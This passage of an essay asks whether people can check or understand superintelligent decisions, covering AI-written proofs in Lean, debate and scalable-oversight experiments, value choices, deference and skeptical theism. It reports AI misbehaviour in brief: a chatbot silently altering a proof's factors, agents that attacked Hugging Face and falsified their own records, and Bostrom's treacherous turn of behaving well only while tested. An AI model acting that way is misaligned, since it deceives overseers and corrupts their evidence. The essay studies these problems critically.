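A prover who claims the sum is 8 has to send a false formula, such as 6*x* + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random *x* the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value (here 61 instead of 51). He then needs another false formula to defend the 61, and in the last step the checker calculates the true value herself. If she picks her numbers from a million possibilities, his chance of fooling her is at most about two in a million. With a hundred variables, she would need only a hundred rounds.

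This result applies only to questions that someone has defined precisely. It covers "Does White win from this position?" but not "Should we close the hospital?", because nobody has written down exactly what would make the answer to the second question yes. The prover may also need far more computing power than any real machine has, and the checker who confirmed that the sum was 7 learned very little about why it was 7.

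### Proofs that computers have checked and people haven't read

In 2026 mathematicians began to receive long proofs written by AI that nobody had yet understood. Many came with a version in *Lean*, a programming language for mathematics. Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, and a computer program checks that it does. This is less ingenious than an interactive proof, because the program has to check the whole proof, but nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

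On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 open problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it claimed progress on about 9% of them. According to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), OpenAI said it had translated the main results of 300 of 719 manuscripts (about 42%) into Lean.

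OpenAI withdrew the missing three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. By 10 October another fourteen had needed repairs, though Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider this normal for research at the frontier. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that he was worried about the proofs that have no Lean version, which are more than half.

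One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which would imply that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, quotes her first reaction to the machine's version: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." The manuscript has a Lean certificate, so the couple were fairly sure it was a proof. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thought that humans had understood almost none of the 372 results as of 7 October.

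Some of the difficulty seems to come from bad writing. A mathematician quoted in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition in future releases. People write unreadable papers too, and if experts can't follow a paper because it is badly explained, that is little evidence about the limits of the human mind.

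Lean can check that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement people wanted. Suppose someone translates Goldbach's conjecture and accidentally writes "the sum of two odd numbers" instead of "the sum of two primes". Lean will accept a proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

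Lean also doesn't check the English version of the proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's chatbot a bad proof that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the right factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a correct proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

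Something similar had happened with a much more important result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September. The problem is a famous question about whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof differs from the paper. In one place, the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and argues differently. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. But mathematicians who study the paper to learn *why* the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no computer has checked. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

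Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical English faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the English can be ambiguous. As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every text. A group of experts can still compare one short statement with its translation, as experts now do.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes most of the fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This solves half of another famous problem but does not help with the other half. A committee of five physicists judged the proof without being able to follow all of its reasoning. It compared the formal statement with the problem and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. The Lean version runs to about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the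 committee as saying of the 1,147-page written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He published a short note and 17 million lines of Lean code. At ten seconds a line, a person working forty hours a week would need nearly 23 years to read them. Independent mathematicians ran the code through several proof-checking programs, and it passed. These programs check that a proof is valid, but not that the statement it proves is the intended one. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* overlooks this when it concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs had unnoticed bugs at once. James Maynard of Oxford, who put his confidence at 98 or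 99%, warned that you have to make sure Lean is proving what you want it to prove. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, since an expert can write the statement in a few lines.

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. People want a proof partly for its ideas, which a certificate doesn't supply.

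They may be able to get the ideas later. One of the October manuscripts proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and within two weeks specialists had unpacked it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that, contrary to what mathematicians had expected, it needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This is some evidence against the strong claim, though a weak kind, because the first proofs that people manage to understand are likely to be the easiest ones. (People had also edited this write-up for readability.)

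### Letting machines argue

Most claims behind a decision can't be written in Lean. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose one AI says that White can force mate in twelve and the other denies it. The first plays White's moves and the second plays Black's, so the judge only has to follow one game of 23 moves instead of 10 quadrillion lines. If Black escapes, either the claim was false or the first AI played badly. If both sides play as well as possible, the result shows whether the claim is true.

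In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to answer reading-comprehension questions about long stories they hadn't read. Two human experts who had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. People chose the right answer 84% of the time after these debates, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert, who might have been arguing for the wrong answer.

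Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024):

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 48% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 88% |

The human judges' error rate fell from 40% to 12%. But these judges were at a disadvantage only because they hadn't read the story. They could have understood it, and a quotation was often enough to show which debater was right. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), also tested debate on questions where the debaters had no extra information but were more capable than the judge. On these questions, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. At least part of a superintelligence's advantage over human judges would be greater capability.

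In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They had AIs of different abilities play games in which one side tries to catch the other out, and rated them the way chess players are rated. From the results, they calculated that oversight of a system 400 points stronger would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 10.0% of the time when the task was to find a deliberate security flaw in code, even with intermediate AIs helping to bridge the gap. These are extrapolations from artificial games, so the exact figures may not mean much, but a method that fails about half the time against a moderately stronger opponent doesn't seem ready for a superintelligence.

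Debate also has a weakness that better judges wouldn't fix. A dishonest debater can produce an argument with a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong, without knowing which one. His honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. If the judge examines ten steps at random, she has a 1% chance of picking the bad one. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described rules meant to prevent this, in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win under these rules without much more computing power than the dishonest one, but only if the argument isn't too sensitive to small errors in those estimates.

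### Why the facts don't settle the choice

Suppose people could check every factual claim a superintelligence made. They would still have to decide what they wanted.

Suppose closing the hospital would pay for a vaccination programme that would prevent 20 deaths a year among people who would then live another 5 years on average. The closure would cause 8 deaths a year among people who would otherwise have lived another 40. If we count deaths, closing the hospital is better by 12 a year. If we count years of life, closing it is much worse, because the programme saves 100 and the closure loses 320. Two people could agree on all of these figures and still disagree about whether to close the hospital, without either being wrong about the facts.

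David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality tend to move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. A belief about means, such as "closing the hospital will pay for the vaccines", can guide your decision only if you already want the vaccines enough. Better knowledge of means often does change people's minds. Someone who favoured the closure might turn against it on learning who would die, but she would do so because she already cares about those people. Someone who didn't care could learn the same fact and still favour the closure.

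We could try to turn the evaluation into a check by writing down a standard in advance, such as "choose whatever saves the most years of life", which the machine could then prove its decision meets. But we would have the same problem as mathematicians have with Lean, where a proof can be valid even if the formal statement doesn't capture what they meant. A rule that counts only years of life might recommend keeping people alive in great pain. A badly chosen standard is also more dangerous than a mistranslated theorem, which does no harm until somebody relies on it, because the standard directs everything the machine does.

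### Would the victims agree?

In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky took a much more trusting view. He argued that if a superintelligence decided to kill us, we would agree with the decision if we understood its reasons. The argument depends on an assumption about moral truth that he himself named, that some things are right whatever anyone happens to want. It seems to need the following steps:

1. There are objective moral truths.
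2. A superintelligence would know them better than we do.
3. It would act on what it knew.
4. Anyone who understood its reasons would agree.

Line 2 is fairly plausible if line 1 is true, since a mind that outperforms us at nearly everything might well be better at ethics. Line 3 doesn't follow from either. A chess expert who wants to lose can use her knowledge to lose, and many people do things they know are wrong. A machine might likewise know exactly what morality requires and have no interest in doing it.

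Line 4 is doubtful even if the other lines are true. A person might understand why her death would be best for the universe and still object to being killed. If Yudkowsky meant that she *ought* to agree, he was not predicting that she would, and his claim offers little comfort.

Yudkowsky later gave up this view. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he describes his earlier confidence about what superintelligence would do as a mistake. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, also from 2008, he argues against the idea that every sufficiently intelligent mind must accept the same moral conclusions, because whether an argument persuades a mind depends on how that mind works. For any mind that accepts an argument's premises and draws its conclusion, one could design another that accepts the premises and does something else. This applies even to logic, since one could build a machine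 that believes "if A then B" and "A" but never concludes B.

This is a good objection to the claim that *all possible* minds would agree. It doesn't show that there are no moral truths, and someone who believes in them can say that minds that don't accept them are mistaken. It also leaves open whether most minds people are likely to build would converge on something like human morality. But Yudkowsky's original argument depended on a guarantee of agreement, which the objection removes.

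Using the 1998 argument as a reason to go along with a superintelligence has a further problem. Suppose one machine kills people because morality requires it, and another kills people because it wants their atoms. Either machine could tell its victims, "You would agree if you understood." A machine could say this whether or not it was true, so hearing it gives the victims no reason to believe it.

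### Deferring to an expert

People constantly act on decisions whose reasoning they can't follow. Most patients couldn't explain why their doctor chose one drug over another. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something because an expert does, even without the expert's evidence. He discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

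People who cannot follow experts' reasoning still have to choose which experts to believe. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), lists five things a layperson can consider: the experts' arguments with each other, their credentials, their track records, whether they have an interest in the answer, and whether other experts agree. Several of these are harder to apply to a superintelligence. The only other experts might be copies of the same program, whose agreement would add no evidence. People also might not know what the superintelligence's interests are, or whether it could win an argument while being wrong.

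In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange considers what to do when a machine is more reliable than we are. One view, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that the machine's answer should replace our own reasons. On this view, if a machine is better than we are at diagnosing tumours, adding our opinion can only make the diagnosis worse. Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which the machine's answer is a strong reason that we weigh together with whatever else we know.

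We can compare these views with an example. Suppose a scan shows either a tumour or a harmless cyst, and the two are equally likely. The machine is right 99% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is (0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8), or about 96%. If they agree, it is about 99.7%. So the doctor should follow the machine either way, as the preemptionist recommends. But the preemptionist ignores whether they disagree, and the machine is about fifteen times as likely to be wrong when they do. That may be a good reason to order another test before operating.

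Lange also worries that people who always defer will lose their skills, leaving nobody able to notice when the machine goes wrong. That would be a real loss, although the doctor's opinion becomes less useful as the machine improves. If the machine were right 99.9999% of the time, her disagreement would hardly justify the test.

These calculations only work for questions whose right answer someone can eventually find out, as a surgeon can find out whether the lump was a tumour. No test can show whether lives or years of life were the right thing to count in the hospital decision, so we can't say that a machine gets such questions right 99% of the time.

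Many philosophers also find it odd to defer on moral questions, even to a reliable adviser. Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat, hears from a trustworthy friend that eating it is wrong, and simply believes her. Eleanor may now have a true belief, but she doesn't understand why it's true, and she can't work out what follows for eggs or leather. She could ask her friend about those too. A society that got all its values this way might behave very well, but it couldn't tell if the adviser's values changed.

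### Track records and results

People can also judge a machine by its track record without understanding its reasoning, but a track record is limited evidence when the failures that matter are rare. If a machine has made 1,000 decisions without a disaster, its disaster rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because a machine with that rate would have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one. At a million decisions a day, that rate would mean 3,000 disasters a day. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, we would need to see about three million decisions without a disaster.

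Even three million good decisions wouldn't help if the next decision were of a different kind. A machine's record of running power stations well is some evidence of how it will run them in future, but weaker evidence of whether it should be given an army. A machine that intended to behave well only until it was given the army would have the same record as one that could be trusted with it.

Judging a decision by its results fails when the results come late. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and it worked. The lead also harmed people's health, especially children's, but most countries took half a century or more to start removing it for that reason. Someone judging the decision by its first ten years of results would have approved of it. If a machine's decisions had effects over centuries, people would have to judge almost all of them by forecasts,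 which might come from the machine itself.

Irreversible decisions are harder to judge by their results, because we may learn the results too late to act on them. One good result doesn't prove much, since even a drunk driver usually gets home safely. Without understanding the machine's reasons, people can still refuse any decision they couldn't undo unless the case for it is overwhelming. But waiting can be irreversible too. If the machine predicts that an epidemic will spread unless people act by Thursday, they can't put off the choice until they understand its reasoning.

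Results also mislead when the machine can change what people see. If the company running the hospital's ambulances also reports how long they take, it can improve the figures without making the ambulances any faster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some records of their own work. People can guard against this by taking independent measurements, as long as the machine can't reach the instruments, just as the checker's coin must stay secret.

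People's approval seems to be the hardest measurement to protect. Suppose a superintelligence makes a major change, and ten years later nearly everyone is glad. They may have come to understand that it was right. They may also have got used to it, or the machine may have persuaded them by means that would have worked equally well for a bad decision. We can't tell which of these happened by asking them whether they are glad.

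## Is belief in incomprehensible minds a form of mysticism?

People who can't follow a machine's reasoning or be sure of its results might decide to have faith in it. Some of Vinge's critics thought faith had been part of the idea from the start.

### What the critics said

Several of these critics were transhumanists themselves. Anders Sandberg, one of the thirteen who commented in 1998, complained that many discussions end when somebody says "we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world". He thought this cut off inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does among religious believers.

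The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who quoted this remark in his own comment, explained that Sandberg had separated several meanings of "singularity" and was attacking only the *Transcension*, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. Sandberg used another name, the *Prediction Horizon*, for a date after which events become too strange for us to predict or understand much. Broderick considered such a horizon a side-effect of our ignorance. The comparison with God's will therefore applies to something like the strong claim, not the weak one.

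Hanson called the word "unknowable" a "mental block" that kept many intelligent people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. Sullivan wrote that he had seen nothing to suggest that belief in minds we are intrinsically unable to understand was more than "religious faith".

The novelist David Brin placed Vinge in a long tradition that he called techno-transcendentalism, the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill. His examples included Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists, and the enthusiasts for nuclear power in the 1950s and space colonies in the 1970s. Brin said he believed in the singularity too, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save us, which is a reason to hope for a singularity but not to expect one.

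The physicist Freeman Dyson accepted the connection with religion cheerfully. The science journalist John Horgan (2026), in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, quotes Dyson's 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions*, which defines God as "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Dyson imagined our descendants turning the whole universe into a thinking machine, and he made no clear distinction between such a mind and God. (Hanson invited him to comment on Vinge's idea, but he wasn't among the thirteen who did.)

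Dyson's definition makes an incomprehensible superintelligence divine, but only by using "God" to mean very little. It doesn't require God to have created anything or to be good. By the same standard, a goldfish's owner is God to the goldfish, because the goldfish can't comprehend her mind.

Scholars of religion have found the same themes in more recent writing. In the journal *Zygon*, Robert Geraci observes that popular writers on robotics and AI almost all reject the God of Judaism and Christianity but still write in the manner of apocalyptic theology. In the doctoral dissertation *Transhumanism*, Sherbert (2024) calls the movement a "religion without religion", a phrase from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. He counts the hope of abolishing death and an unwavering faith in a predetermined future event among its Christian inheritances. A reader commenting on Dale Carrico's blog post *The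 Superlative Summary* (2007) took Carrico, a persistent critic of transhumanism, to be saying that believers in the singularity are religious cultists.

These critics make at least three complaints about the claim that some minds are beyond human understanding: it comes from religion, it stops inquiry, and no evidence could count against it.

### Does a religious origin matter?

In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like the creation story in Genesis, although Lemaître's priesthood was not evidence for or against it. Most of the doubters accepted the idea after astronomers reported in 1965 that they had found radiation left over from the early universe.

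Sherbert says he is examining the religious structure of transhumanist thought and its ethical implications, not assessing whether its predictions are feasible. One of his examples, also from Derrida, is sovereignty. Supreme authority belonged first to God, then to kings who ruled in God's name, and later to the people. If that history is right, democracy has theological origins, but that isn't a reason to reject it.

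Carrico's reader made a similar point by comparing homeopathic remedies with antibiotics. People take both for much the same reasons, so you have to examine the medicines themselves to learn that only antibiotics cure infections.

A wish can still affect how much weight we should give someone's opinion. If he would have believed in superhuman minds whatever the evidence, his belief isn't evidence that they exist. In his reply to Brin, Vinge said he suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs". Max More, another of the thirteen, said the singularity combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian hopes for the end of the world, and that people should examine it critically precisely because it was attractive. A second commenter on Carrico's post doubted that anyone inside the movement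 could do so impartially. If that's true, outsiders should check the arguments, though several insiders criticised Vinge quite hard in 1998.

The view that people can understand everything has religious roots too. Johannes Kepler, who worked out how the planets move, believed that God had made human minds in his own image so that they could share his thoughts. Sherbert lists the idea that humans are exceptional and God-like among the beliefs that transhumanists inherited from Christianity. That idea fits the view that people can understand everything rather well, perhaps better than it fits the view that they can't. If a religious origin were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both views.

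### Does it stop people from thinking?

Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for even trying to analyse the world after superintelligence, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge didn't quite rebuke them, but he said he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that if the change came slowly it would be "a matter of life and death" that people engaged in it.

Neither Hanson nor Sandberg offered more than personal impressions of how many people had stopped thinking, and the 1998 discussion contained plenty of analysis. Mitchell Porter, for instance, suggested listing every question on which accounts of the singularity disagree and making a grid with one axis for each. Three yes-or-no questions would give a grid of eight possible futures, with empty cells for those nobody had thought about yet. People can do this without understanding any of a superintelligence's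 thoughts. Vinge liked the idea because comparing possible futures can help people decide which early signs to watch for.

A belief that discourages inquiry may still be true. For about two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists, so anyone who stopped looking after that lost nothing.

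But Wantzel had a proof, and nobody has one for the strong claim. The claim also doesn't specify which decisions are beyond us. Suppose people face ten puzzling decisions, and nine of them are incomprehensible. A team that studies all ten will waste most of its effort but understand one. If it had given up, it would have understood none and wouldn't know that it could have done better. So even someone who accepts the strong claim has little reason to give up on any particular decision before trying, unless trying would take a great deal of resources.

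If anything, the weak claim gives people more to do, because they can look for ways to save time. Vinge's later wording, "less understandable", also allows for this work. Sandberg also worries that people come to see the singularity as all-powerful destiny and feel helpless. This worry seems to depend on people believing that the singularity is inevitable, which someone could believe while still expecting to understand every step.

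### Can anyone test it?

A player can test the weak claim on a chess program in an evening. She writes down the move she expects the program to make each time, then counts how often she was right.

The strong claim, that there is at least one decision no human could ever understand, is harder to test. If people come to understand one decision, a defender can point to another, and if they fail for a century, an opponent can say they need more time. The statement "Some diseases have no possible cure" is hard to test for the same reason. Doctors can't refute it by curing one disease or confirm it by failing to cure another, since a cure might still turn up. But it isn't mystical, and it may well be true.

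The claim that every disease has a possible cure is just as hard to test, for the same reasons. So is the view that people could eventually understand any decision, and Sullivan conceded that he might never know if he was wrong about that. If being hard to test made a claim mystical, that view would be mystical too.

Both statements about disease are easier to test when they include details. A doctor might say that a particular disease is incurable because it destroys cells the body can't replace, and other doctors could then try to replace those cells. A defender of the strong claim could likewise say which kind of idea people can't grasp, and which feature of the human mind stops them from grasping it.

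### Skeptical theism

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about reasons that may be beyond us. *Skeptical theism* is the view that our failure to see a reason God might have for permitting an evil is no evidence that there is none. Its main target is an argument by the philosopher William Rowe, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* explains using his example of a fawn. A forest fire traps the fawn and burns it horribly, and it lies in agony for several days before it dies. In simplified form, Rowe argues:

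1. A perfectly good, all-powerful God would prevent such suffering unless he had a good enough reason to allow it.
2. We can see no such reason.
3. So there probably isn't one.
4. So there is probably no such God.

Skeptical theists reject the step from line 2 to line 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, Stephen Wykstra revived discussion of this old idea in 1984. Rowe (2006), who published a reply to Wykstra, says that Wykstra's paper significantly advanced the position. Wykstra compared God's knowledge with a parent's and ours with an infant's, and *Sceptical theism, the parent analogy, and many goods* (2022) gives the infant's age as one month. When a nurse vaccinates a baby that young, the baby can't see any reason for the needle, but that isn't evidence that her parents have none.

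Failing to see something is good evidence that it isn't there only if you would probably have seen it. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a dog is in your kitchen, and you would have a 99% chance of noticing it if it were there. If you look and see no dog, the chance that there is one falls to about 1%. If you were instead looking for a flea, which you would have only a 1% chance of noticing, the chance would fall from 50% to only about 49.7%. Skeptical theists think that we are similarly unlikely to notice God's reasons, so our failure to see them is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

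This part of their view is sensible, and people can accept it without believing in God, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. It also applies to a superintelligence. If one closed a hospital and we could see no good reason, that alone would be only weak evidence that it had none. But failing to understand the decision wouldn't make good reasons any more likely, just as failing to find a flea doesn't make it any more likely that you have one.

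The parent analogy also has problems. A baby grows up, and within a few years her parents can tell her what the needle was for. She therefore illustrates only the weak claim, since the strong one would require her to remain a baby for ever. In *Reconsidering the parent analogy* (2012), Trent Dougherty argues that this use of the comparison has only one defence, which is seriously flawed. Shields (2021), in *Representing the Parent Analogy*, still finds the comparison helpful when combined with the idea that God could have a general reason for not revealing his particular reasons to us.

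*The parent analogy* (2016) objects that comparing God to a parent and us to infants leads us to expect a different amount of inexplicable evil from the amount we find. Whether or not this is right about God, the same comparison could be tested in a similar way for a superintelligence. If its mind were as far beyond ours as parents' minds are beyond a month-old baby's, we should understand almost none of its decisions. If we could understand 900 out of 1,000, the comparison would be wrong, even if the other 100 were beyond us.

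### Unseen reasons and moral judgment

In *Sceptical theism*, McBrayer (2015) reports a further charge that consistent skeptical theists would suffer from moral paralysis. For example, if God might have a hidden reason for letting a child drown in a pond, a passer-by may wonder whether rescuing the child would do more harm than good.

She could answer that hidden considerations cancel out. Suppose saving the child is worth 100 points, and the consequences she can't foresee are as likely to add 10,000 points as to subtract them. These average out to zero, so the rescue is still worth 100. But skeptical theists can't easily say this, because they hold that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know about are representative of all that exist. They therefore have no good reason to think the unknown ones balance.

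The same paralysis would follow if people answered every apparent atrocity by a superintelligence with "It may have its reasons". They can avoid this by comparing explanations. Paul Draper argued about God this way in 1989, asking which hypothesis best accounts for the pain and pleasure we observe. Suppose people think a machine is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good machine would close a hospital for no visible reason in 1 case out of 100, while a bad one would do so in 10. After an unexplained closure, the chance that the machine is good falls from 50% to about 9%. People can reach this conclusion while accepting that a good machine would sometimes have reasons they couldn't see.

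The comparison between God and a superintelligence fails in an important respect, because nothing guarantees that a machine's hidden reasons are good. Theists usually hold that God is good by definition, so any hidden reason he has must be a good one. With a machine, people could be like a baby being carried down a corridor, who can't understand the reasons of the person carrying her, whether that person is a nurse or a kidnapper.

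In the 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher has some sympathy for the view that a more intelligent being is more likely to discover objective moral truths, if there are any, and to act on them. Even if that view is right, it is far from guaranteed that such a being would do either.

A superintelligence would also be a physical system with a history, which gives people options that believers don't have with God. People could examine how they trained it, or give a copy slightly different information and see whether it made the same decision. Its makers might influence what it wants, and they could decide not to build it.

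Danaher's main point is that people who fear AI, like skeptical theists, appeal to what we can't see. Suppose engineers keep an AI in a closed environment, test it many times, and find that it always behaves well. Bostrom warns that it may be pretending until they release it, a possibility he calls the *treacherous turn*. He thinks we can't infer that a machine is safe just because it seems safe, much as the skeptical theist thinks we can't infer that an evil is pointless just because it seems pointless. Danaher wonders whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom, and finds no clear answer in Bostrom's book. He argues that this may reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or be another reason to share his fears.

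Which of these is right seems to depend on what other evidence people can get. A machine that behaves well because it is deceiving its testers has to work out, somewhere in its reasoning, that they are testing it. If researchers could reliably detect that reasoning, then not finding it would be some evidence against deception, as with the dog in the kitchen. If they couldn't, good behavior would be weak evidence, and Bostrom's warning would be hard to dismiss.

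### Telling a limit from a mystery

Someone who believes the strong claim can reply that a limit on human minds would be no more mystical than a limit on a dog's mind. Dogs can't learn chess, and nobody thinks this is because chess is supernatural. Human brains are also finite products of evolution, and McGinn presented cognitive closure as an ordinary fact about such brains. This is a good answer to Sullivan's charge of religious faith because it shows that the claim doesn't have to rely on anything supernatural, but it gives no evidence that the claim is true.

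Researchers understand some of a dog's limits well. Most people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in their eyes, and dogs have two, so dogs have trouble telling red from green. In 1989 Jay Neitz and colleagues tested dogs' colour vision by rewarding them for choosing the one panel out of three that was a different colour. This limit has a known cause and affects only some pairs of colours. If the dogs had easily picked out a red panel from two equally bright green ones, the researchers would have had to reconsider. A person can also compensate for the limit, for instance by building the dog a device that beeps at red.

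Nobody can yet describe the supposed limit on human understanding in this much detail. That makes the strong claim vague, but it doesn't make it mystical. People knew that dogs couldn't follow a conversation long before they knew much about brains.

Belief in incomprehensible minds would become mystical if its defenders let nothing count against it. Jonback quotes a similar objection to skeptical theism from the philosopher Ian Wilks. A skeptical theist would have to allow that God may have made the Sun orbit the Earth, and that the astronomical evidence against this, however strong, may be due to some unknown divine strategy. Someone could protect the strong claim in the same way by saying, whenever people seemed to understand a superintelligence's decision, that they had understood only a story it made up for them. This could be true of a particular decision, and people could look for signs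 of it. But if he said it about every decision, whatever they found, he would no longer be describing a limit on human understanding. His opponents can make the same mistake by answering every failure to understand with "You need more time".

Another bad sign is that people invoke mystery only where it suits them. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Will Technology Help Us Transcend the Human Condition* observes that prophets of the singularity take "anything can happen" to mean that we will be able to do anything we like. If the world after the singularity is unimaginable, we have no good reason to expect either salvation or extinction. Anyone who expects one of them must rely on something they think they know about superintelligent minds, such as what those minds will want, and others can ask how they know it.

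The comparison with dogs also requires that both humans and a superintelligence have limits, because Fodor's argument about finite minds applies to a superintelligence too. Someone who says a superintelligence could understand absolutely everything, including itself, is exempting it from the kind of limit they attribute to all other minds.

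## Do questions that cannot be answered count against the claim?

A mind that understood absolutely everything would know why anything exists. No human knows this, and perhaps there is nothing to know. Critics can use questions like this one against the claim that superintelligent minds are beyond us, and they can do it in two ways. We can call one argument the *charge of mysticism*:

1. Anyone who says a superintelligence's reasons are beyond us is saying that some questions, such as "Why did it do that?", have answers no human could ever understand.
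2. Believing in answers that no human could ever understand is mysticism.
3. So the claim that a superintelligence's reasons are beyond us is mysticism.

The other, the *no-answer argument*, is about questions that defeat every mind:

1. Some questions have no answer for any mind.
2. However intelligent a mind is, it can't know an answer that doesn't exist.
3. So greater intelligence doesn't give a mind access to a higher kind of truth.

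People can have good reason to believe in an answer they can't give, so such a belief need not be mystical. In 1949 the mathematician John Nash proved that whoever moves first in Hex can always force a win. The game can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had it, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then use that strategy himself, because an extra stone never hurts. The proof doesn't show how to win, and nobody has written down a winning strategy for a 19-by-19 board. People may find one eventually, so this isn't an answer beyond all human understanding. But Nash had an argument for believing in a strategy he couldn't describe, and someone could in principle have an argument for believing in a reason that nobody could describe.

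The third line of the no-answer argument does not follow from the second. Suppose there are ten questions that humans could never answer, and seven of them have no answer. A superintelligence might still answer the other three. To make the third line follow, the critic has to add that *every* question humans could never answer is also beyond all other minds, which is what believers in the strong claim deny.

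### The First Cause

Yudkowsky and Sullivan argued about one of these questions in 1996. In *Sites*, a message dated 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay meant to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". Sullivan replied eleven days later and put quotation marks around "solving the First Cause", one of the supposed achievements of the superintelligent Powers. The First Cause is whatever explains why anything exists.

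Sullivan thought that the universe was like a complicated clock, perhaps with "dice in the spring" to allow for quantum mechanics. Since people can act as universal computers, he found it hard to see how such a universe could produce any problem we couldn't understand, "apart from existence".

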